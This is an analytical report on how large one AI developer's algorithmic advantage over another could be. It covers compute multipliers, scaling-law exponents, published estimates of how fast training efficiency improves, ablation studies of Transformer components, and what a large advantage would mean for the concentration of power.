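# How large an algorithmic advantage in AI could be, and what it would mean for the balance of power

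## What an algorithmic advantage is and how it is measured

A developer has an algorithmic advantage in AI when its methods let it train a model as good as a rival's with less computing power. A hardware advantage, by contrast, means owning more chips. Most leading developers have some of both, and outsiders have trouble telling the two apart. The size of the algorithmic advantage matters for the balance of power. If better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of two or three, the companies and countries with the most chips will tend to stay ahead. If better methods can cut it by a factor of a hundred, one company could overtake rivals that own far more hardware, and power could become highly concentrated.

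In the simplest case, two developers, Alder and Birch, have equal chips, but one has better methods. Each carries out a *training run*, the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations the run takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), though people also use the word for the chips that perform them. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

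Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each train a model with 10^25 FLOP, and Alder's model is better. Suppose also that Birch, with its existing methods, would need 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match Alder's model. Alder's methods then have a *compute multiplier* of 3 over Birch's, which many papers call a "compute-equivalent gain". Because the comparison is between two developers at one date, 3 is also Alder's algorithmic advantage.

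Birch can get this answer without training the bigger model, by training a series of small ones and fitting a *scaling law*, a curve that relates a model's prediction error to its compute. The usual form is L = E + a × C^(−α), where L is the error (the "loss"), C is compute, and E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows, and it tends to be small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted an exponent of 0.093 to a modern language model, which means that ten times more compute removes only about a fifth of the removable error. Researchers therefore prefer to state improvements in terms of compute, because a change that reduces error only slightly can have the same effect as several times more hardware.

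*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the compute multiplier. Alder's 10^25 FLOP are equivalent to 3 × 10^25 FLOP using Birch's methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the multiplier's effect to growth in the hardware fleet, which is a good comparison as long as we remember that effective compute is always measured relative to a reference method.

"Algorithmic" is also a slightly misleading word, because the methods include everything except the compute: the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts it, and the choice and cleaning of the data. Improvements in data may matter most. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model design a 3.7-fold gain. They suspect that the gain from data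 is smaller for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text.

### Why the multiplier is a function

Gundlach and colleagues define the multiplier formally. If a new method with compute C/f(C) matches an old method with compute C on a fixed measure of performance, the multiplier is f(C). In the example, C is the 3 × 10^25 FLOP that Birch would need, C/f(C) is the 10^25 FLOP that Alder used, and f(C) is 3.

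We write f(C) because f can change with the size of the run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) plots capability against the logarithm of compute as a straight line. Some improvements raise the whole line by the same amount, so the horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the same everywhere and f is constant. Other improvements make the line steeper, so the distance, and therefore f, grows with scale.

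The scaling law gives the same result in symbols. Let the old method's removable error be a₁ × C^(−α₁) and the new method's a₂ × C^(−α₂), with the same unremovable part E. Setting the old error at C equal to the new error at C/f and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is constant. If the new exponent is larger, f grows without limit as C grows. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, a standard language-model design before 2017, and 0.093 for the Transformer, which replaced it. With those values, f grows roughly as C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's multiplier.

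Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a developer can measure a constant multiplier with one experiment at any size, including a small one. If the multiplier depends on scale, the developer has to test at many sizes, and the size it cares about most takes the most compute to test. So Alder may not know how large its own advantage is.

It also means that the same algorithmic gain can be measured in two ways, with different results. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the year's gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3. But the company could instead use its 2026 methods with the 2025 budget of 10^25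 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5. Both figures are correct, but for a rival trying to catch up with an existing model, the relevant question is how much compute its own methods would need to match that model.

The choice of the old method matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues examine a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The multiplier of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A multiplier in the thousands relative to the methods of 2012 is therefore a poor guide to competition today, since no leading developer is training LSTMs. An algorithmic advantage has to be measured against the rival's current methods.

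### Rate, headroom and gap

Arguments about algorithmic advantage often go wrong by quoting a number for one quantity in support of a claim about another.

The *rate* of progress is how fast the compute needed for a fixed result falls. If a given test score takes half as much compute this year as last year, the rate is 2x per year. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report this rate regularly. *Headroom* is the total improvement in methods that is still possible. An algorithmic advantage is a third quantity, the *gap*, which is how many times as much compute one developer's methods need as another's to get the same result on the same day.

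The gap between developers can be small even when progress is fast. If methods improve 10-fold a year but every new idea reaches every developer within a month, through publications or departing staff, the leader is never more than about 1.2 times ahead. Progress can also be slow even when headroom is large. If methods could still improve 10,000-fold but improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, reaching that limit would take about 23 years, and a developer with a full year's lead would have a 1.5-fold advantage.

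Headroom limits how large the gap can be. If Birch's methods could improve 20 times before hitting the limit, Alder can be at most 20 times ahead, because Alder faces the same limit. A hundredfold advantage therefore requires at least a hundredfold of headroom, though headroom alone does not produce the advantage.

Much of the published work cannot measure the gap between developers, because its models leave that gap out. Researchers rarely observe methods directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, they usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, meaning the growth in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. To get one number for the field, they tend to assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) states this assumption openly and notes that it would not hold if progress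 were proprietary. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI says that its author's own earlier estimate assumed equal software quality, and calls that assumption "clearly false".

One study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), does separate the quantities. It splits the differences in 809 language models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, into training compute, progress shared by everyone, an effect for each developer, and a remainder for each model. Shared progress multiplied compute efficiency by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. The developer effects had a much wider spread. Relative to a group of small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

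This gap is weak evidence for a large one at the frontier. The baseline of 1 is a set of small developers, many of which aren't trying to lead. The developer effect also includes help from stronger "teacher" models, which is hardly a better method in the ordinary sense. And models from the *same* developer differed by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, after adjusting for release date and compute. With that much variation within one company, a ratio of dozens between two companies doesn't necessarily mean that one knows something the other doesn't.

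### From months of lead to a multiple

People usually describe a lead in time ("they are six months behind"). If methods improve at a steady rate of g times a year and the leader is t years ahead, the advantage is

m = g^t.

Published estimates of g mostly run from about 2 to 10, with very wide error bars.

| Yearly rate g | Advantage from a 3-month lead | From 6 months | From 1 year | Lead needed for 10 times | Lead needed for 100 times |
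|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 | 1 year | 2 years |

In this report, an advantage under 10 times is *modest*, one of 100 times or more is *large*, and the range between is the contested middle. These are working labels, and neither threshold has special significance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about 5 times a year. At that pace, a tenfold advantage equals about 17 months of compute growth, and a hundredfold advantage nearly three years.

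The formula is easy to misuse because t must be a lead in methods, while outsiders see a lead in finished models. Suppose Birch matches Alder's model six months late. If compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and methods improve by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year, or about 3.9 in six months. Only a factor of 1.7 comes from better methods, and the remaining factor of 2.2 comes from more chips.

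Treating t as constant also assumes that the follower improves at the leader's pace, a fixed distance behind. If Alder's algorithms improve by a factor of 10 each year and Birch's by only 3, the gap widens by a factor of 3.3 every year, and from an equal start it passes 100 in just under four years. The formula also doesn't allow for a sudden jump. A single secret method that brought a 50-fold improvement would put Alder 50 times ahead on the day it worked, whatever the yearly average had been. Most of the disagreement about large advantages is about whether either of these exceptions is realistic.

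### What one number leaves out

Some improvements have no multiplier. If the old method stops improving at a certain level, no amount of compute lets it match the new one above that level, and f is undefined there. Patel and Han argue that the real contribution of model design is close to this. As runs grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, and computation becomes too slow to be useful. Much design work went into removing these obstacles, and its main benefit was to make larger runs possible. A multiplier of 3.7 misses most of this benefit because it comes from experiments far too small to run into the obstacles.

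Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes which research tasks an AI can do at all from how much work it does per unit of compute. Economists' standard model of research counts effort in a single unit, so enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A tenfold advantage in work per unit of compute may be worth little to a developer whose AI cannot do research tasks that a rival's can.

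The second quantity also depends on the cost of running a model, which a training multiplier does not cover. If Alder and Birch had identical training methods but Alder's models cost a fifth as much to run, Alder could run five times as many copies on the same chips. Training and running costs can also move in opposite directions. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. However, these models cost much more per answer.

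Estimates also depend on the test used to measure performance. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, their estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5 times to 11 times. Estimates can vary even within one test. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites earlier work on image recognition, where the time it took for the required compute to halve varied by up to a factor of ten depending on the performance threshold chosen. Developers can also train toward popular tests, which inflates their apparent advantage.

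Prediction error on ordinary text is harder to game, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common measure for comparing developers. Perplexity is the same error on a different scale. But the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The error also varies with the data and with how a developer splits text into units, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published figures as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining error, though almost three years separate them. Judging by that error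 alone, one would conclude that OpenAI had hardly improved its models in that time.

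## How fast AI training has become more efficient

Researchers estimate the yearly rate of algorithmic progress in two main ways. The simpler one is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the least compute any model has used to reach it falls over time. If the first model to pass a test used 10^24 FLOP, and another model passed it two years later with 4 × 10^22 FLOP, the requirement fell 25-fold in two years, or 5-fold a year.

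The other way is to fit one equation to many models at once. A bare version is

capability = a + b × log₁₀(C) + c × Y,

where C is training compute and Y is the date in years. Here b is the number of points that ten times more compute buys, and c is the number of points that models gain in a year with no extra compute. To hold capability fixed over a year, log₁₀(C) has to fall by c/b, so the rate is g = 10^(c/b). With b = 10 and c = 5, that is about 3.2 times a year. The result is very sensitive to b. If b were 5 instead of 10, the same yearly gain in points would imply a rate of 10 times a year.

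Both methods need each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, and models reach top scores on most tests too quickly for one test to be useful for long. The first method therefore often relies on a handful of models and sometimes gives absurd results. Anson Ho, who worked on several of the estimates below, found an estimated improvement of 30,000 times a year when he reviewed the literature for Epoch AI's newsletter. The second method uses more models and averages over many levels of capability, but it has to assume a particular form of scaling law. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that this form is unlikely to be exactly right.

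### The estimates

The best-known early figure comes from image recognition. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular open-source classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected the prediction errors of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which each model's size and its amount of training data count for more with every passing year:

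L = A/N^α × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + B/D^β × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀)).

N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters), D is the amount of data, and Y₀ is a reference year. The two exponential terms represent better methods. The team tried about 90 versions of this equation and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), so efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Researchers usually put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000 times, though there is a separate dispute about what makes up that total.

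Versions of the equation in which the exponents changed over time did almost as well, so we can't tell from these data whether better methods help equally at every scale or help large runs more.

Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces prediction error with a capability score built from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A statistical model jointly fits one capability number for each AI system and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, so two systems can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. By this measure, training efficiency improved about sixfold a year. A single number is a crude summary of a system's abilities. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on one that uses images.

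Aaron Scher estimated the rate of "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls, at 16 to 60 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better methods cut the cost of running models by a factor of about 3 a year, after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. This figure is only loosely comparable to the others, because a company can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

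Ho's best guess in 2026 was that training efficiency grows 10-fold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He said these numbers could easily change, but he still thinks "several times per year" is safe because different approaches and case studies support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which works out to an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

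Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies. He suspects that the companies measure the gains at the new model's larger training budget, which would mean that part of each gain comes from growth in compute.

The width of Ho's range matters more for the balance of power than its middle. A developer whose methods are a year ahead would have a twofold advantage at the bottom of the range and a fiftyfold advantage at the top.

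### Why the estimates could be badly wrong

The most damaging criticism concerns the difference between developers, which this kind of study leaves out. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at a given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the equation gives the wrong answer if that assumption is false and developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

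Suppose Alder has much better methods than Birch. Alder stops at a modest training run because that is enough to lead the market, while Birch tries to make up the difference with a huge one, and the two models end up about equally good. A researcher who assumes equal methods will conclude that Birch's extra resources made almost no difference, and will set b, the value of compute, too low. Since the rate of progress is 10^(c/b), the researcher will then overestimate it. The estimate can also be too low if the developers with the most data and compute have the best methods, because the researcher will attribute the methods' effect to the resources.

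Whitfill doesn't claim to know which case is correct, but notes that experimenters who hold methods fixed and vary only the amount of data find an exponent β of around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Because the rate of progress equals β_year divided by β, a first-pass correction would cut the growth rate by a factor of nine. The headline halving time of 8.4 months would become about six years, equivalent to growth of only about 1.1 times a year.

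I would not put much weight on the figure of nine, and neither does Whitfill, who notes that the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill's simulation is more informative about how wrong such estimates can be. It uses the real dataset sizes and dates and assumes a true rate of 45% a year. When better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5), the fit gave a rate of 16.5%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it gave 93%. The size of these errors depends on how much developers are assumed to differ, which nobody has measured well.

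Scher's high figure is also sensitive to gaps in the data. The estimate tracks the least compute used to reach each level over time, starting from the first model to reach it. The dataset can include only models whose compute outsiders can estimate, which leaves out many proprietary models, so the starting point may be an inefficient model. xAI's Grok 3 is the most likely example. If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than it needed, an ordinary later model will look like a breakthrough in efficiency. Removing two data points lowers the average slope from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude a year, or from about 58-fold to 44-fold. The median does not change, so it is the better figure to use. The missing models may also bias the estimate downward, since some of them were probably more efficient than those in the dataset.

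Tuning models to benchmarks also raises the estimates. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more doubt about fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

Experiments avoid several of these problems, since the experimenter knows the compute and chooses the methods. They also give lower numbers. Patel and Han found gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from model design over six years. They also found that the two kinds of improvement barely interact, so it is reasonable to multiply the gains, which gives about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter derives 2.23-fold a year from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on model design. However, both sets of experiments used small models and public methods, and neither included what happens after pretraining. I therefore read them as a tentative lower bound on the rate at the frontier.

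### Gains after pretraining

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the company's pretraining losses going back to 2023, in reply to OpenAI's release of its own. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to Kaplan, better methods have been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years.

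The disclosure surprised people who estimate compute from outside the company. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replies there that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models and now thinks several of them used less than 10^26. The word "most" in the disclosure allows exceptions, and Nesov suspects that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

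Errors like this affect estimates of how fast efficiency improves. If outsiders overstate a model's compute threefold, they understate the efficiency of its training threefold. A constant error wouldn't change the yearly trend, but a growing one would. The disclosure also resembles Whitfill's first case, in which the developer with better methods trains with less compute and observers overestimate progress as a result. It doesn't prove that pattern, because the compute of Anthropic's rivals is still unknown.

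Kaplan's second set of figures compares pretraining loss with a capability index, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
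| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

Losses can be compared only within one company, because each company measures them on its own data. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but they are 22 points apart on the index. That is more than the 16 points between Anthropic's Fable 5 of June 2026 and its strongest internal model in November. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

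A great deal of recent progress happened after pretraining, where Ho and colleagues' method could not have detected it. It is harder to say how much of this was progress in efficiency, because reinforcement learning also takes compute and there is too little public data on how much. Suppose Alder spends 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and another 10^25 on reinforcement learning to get a model that its old methods could have matched only with 10^26. If we count all the compute, Alder's methods improved 5-fold. Someone who counts only the pretraining compute would report a 10-fold improvement, and someone who looks only at pretraining loss would report none.

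Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, splits that trend by company and attributes the acceleration to OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024, but their pace of improvement similarly doubled in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up and took the lead. nostalgebraist suggests that this may be the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reaching a second company later. If so, the frontier trend combines the separate histories of two developers and doesn't measure how fast everyone's methods improved.

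Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster, at least at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, so methods are not necessarily improving seven times as fast.

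gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an unexciting explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in quick succession. I find this plausible, and it would make the recent slope a poor guide to 2027. It also shows how one company's methods can stand nearly still in its released models for two years and then jump, while a yearly average smooths over both.

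### How much of the progress is better data

If training efficiency improved tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. But Ho observes in Epoch AI's newsletter that their designs are not all that different. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with newer variants of some components, and these changes hardly seem enough to explain a factor of a million.

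Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement came from better data, and Ho largely agrees. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter and rewrite their text, mix sources in tested proportions, and add synthetic data, which is text generated by other models, often for the tasks they want a model to do well. Spending on data is consistent with this explanation. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

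In the most direct test, by Patel and Han, improvements in data contributed much more than improvements in model design. Their oldest dataset, OpenWebText from 2019, contained about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, from 2025, drew on scrapes of the whole web and used filters trained to predict which pages improve a model. Because the datasets differed, the researchers could not use prediction error to compare the models fairly, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks instead.

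Large models probably gain less from such filtering, and aggressive filtering leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times, which hurts the model. The gains from selecting from a fixed stock of human writing are also limited. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend that stock.

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce some of the largest measured savings in training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, a more than thirtyfold reduction. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. If it is included, the first distilled model saves nothing, so the thirtyfold saving is available only to a developer that already has access to a stronger model. Distillation can help a developer catch up, but the saving doesn't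 measure how far the developer's own methods could take it beyond the stronger model.

Synthetic data can also make a hardware advantage look like an algorithmic one. Kaplan says compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, even with training runs below 10^26 FLOP, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. A developer with many chips can use them to generate and test data, then train a better model with a smaller final run. An observer who sees only the final run will credit the developer with better methods, though part of the advantage may come from the compute used earlier.

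Data probably cannot explain all of the progress. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress, and Ho is not convinced that any explanation so far accounts for the numbers.

### From the rate to the gap between developers

A yearly rate converts a lead in methods into a multiple, but we can learn very little from it about who is ahead. Scher's catch-up rate is especially easy to misread. If the compute needed for last year's capabilities falls 16-fold or more in a year, Birch will soon have enough compute to do what Alder could do last year. So the catch-up rate can be fast even when the gap is small, and part of the rate may even come from followers copying the leader.

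Comparing finished models doesn't reveal the gap either. On Anthropic's index, its Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, though 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November 2026, so a 3-point lead equals about four weeks of progress at that rate. Even if training efficiency improved 50-fold a year, the top of Ho's range, a four-week lead in methods would make training only about 1.35 times as efficient.

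But that calculation assumes the two companies used similar amounts of compute. If Astra used five times as much compute as Fable 5.2, Anthropic's methods would be at least five times as efficient, even though the two models' scores are close. If Astra used a fifth as much, OpenAI would have the better methods despite Astra's lower score. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data.

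## Whether the gains came from a few jumps or many small steps

A threefold improvement in a year could come from one discovery or from six that each bring a 1.2-fold improvement. If progress consists of small steps, a developer can get far ahead only by finding many that its competitors have missed, and it loses little when one leaks. If a few jumps account for most of the progress, a single secret could be worth more than all of a company's other improvements combined.

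### Taking a Transformer apart

Ho and colleagues got their figure of 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023 by fitting a trend, which doesn't identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach and colleagues looked for those inventions with experiments called *ablations*. They built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older equivalent, and retrained the model. The method gives a compute multiplier for each component.

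| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adjusting parameters with the AdamW procedure instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67 |
| Newer ("rotary") way of representing word order | 1.44 |
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm instead of layer normalization) | 1.09 |
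| Different schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05 |

None of these changes alone doubled efficiency, and their combined effect was smaller than the table suggests. When the team reverted four components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 expected from the separate results. Similarly, multiplying the separate gains gave an expected 21.7-fold improvement from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward.

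The team explains the shortfall by analogy with a Ford Model T engine, which would work worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Anyone who swapped the parts one at a time would overestimate what each had contributed. The size of the shortfall depends on the measurement method. The four components give a 2.7-fold gain when measured with individual training runs, instead of 1.33-fold with fitted curves. Even so, a developer with ten tricks that each give a 1.3-fold gain when tested alone shouldn't expect the gains to multiply to almost 14-fold.

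The team then added published estimates for improvements it could not easily test: about 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. The total was still only about 76 times, and 22,000 is nearly 300 times larger than that.

### Gains that grow with scale

The second set of experiments offers an explanation. It compared how fast error fell as compute grew in LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's error fell faster. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an error of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The small components had much less effect on how fast error fell. A Transformer with four of them reverted to older versions had a scaling exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

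The small changes seem to help about equally at every scale, while the change of architecture helps more in larger training runs. The team extrapolates the Transformer's advantage to about 77-fold at the scale of training runs in 2017, when Google researchers introduced it. Ho and colleagues had attributed a similar 60-fold gain to the same change.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other improvement that grows with scale, which corrected an earlier mistake. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model only by using less data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. With ten times more compute, a developer following this advice would make the model 5.4 times bigger and use only 1.9 times more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly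 3.2 times each. This is called *Chinchilla scaling*, after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Later research traced the 2020 error partly to the small models used in the original experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute wasted by following the older advice. For a budget C, they use Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to calculate the error from the model size and data that the advice prescribes, then find the least compute that could have reached the same error with a better balance of the two. The ratio of C to that amount is almost exactly 1 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2 at 10^20, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, and about 18 at 10^24. The mistake therefore wasted almost no compute at the scale where researchers could look for it inexpensively. How much it wasted in practice is less clear, because nobody knows how closely most developers followed either the older advice or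 the corrected version.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for typical notable models in 2023, the extrapolated efficiency gain is 352-fold from switching from LSTMs to Transformers and 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts, for which the team took a twofold estimate from other papers. Together these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the progress. Adding the Chinchilla correction, the other scale-dependent change, brings the share to 88%. At 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of inventions gives only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have given through cheaper hardware.

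### One history, two baselines

If this account is right, a steady yearly rate of progress doesn't require a steady supply of ideas. Steven Byrnes gives a thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then changes only the size of its training runs until 2025, and the switch gives a 50-fold gain at the 2018 scale and a 500-fold gain at the 2025 scale. A researcher who uses the LSTM as the baseline will find that the company's algorithms became ten times better after 2018, or 39% better each year, while one who uses the company's 2018 Transformer will find no improvement.

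Both calculations are correct, and the difference comes from compute. The training compute of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so a measure that grows with compute also grows with time, and data on released models can't easily separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. The mixture-of-experts models that Gundlach and colleagues measured against two baselines show the same effect.

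### How well the result holds up

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the pattern. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI and Forethought discuss, put it above 20,000 at a scale close to 10^23 FLOP. The version for the 2026 ICML conference accounted for a gain of 6,930 times by 2023. The total varies so much because a small error in a slope becomes a large error far from the data. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress throughout that range.

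One objection, from Epoch AI's newsletter, is that the study extrapolates about five orders of magnitude from runs under 10^18 FLOP (under 10^17 for the LSTMs), and nobody has checked that the trends hold that far. The comparison may also have put LSTMs at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have done little comparable work on LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. But the Transformer's success at much larger scales makes it unlikely that its advantage disappears just above the scale tested.

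Some evidence suggests that the study understates the role of scale. It treats mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of 2 times, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The gain is 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP in the other. These estimates differ widely, but if either is close, mixture-of-experts counts as one of the jumps, and the small changes in the study then add up to only about 1.3 times.

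Other evidence suggests that the study missed some of the small steps. In a follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach compares two estimates of small-scale progress between 2019 and 2023. The inventions in the original study would account for a 2.85-fold gain, while the trend from an open training contest implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach thinks some of the difference comes from tricks that wouldn't work in larger models, but that the study probably also left out real innovations. The study covered well-known ideas, and the gains from a hundred obscure ones could add up.

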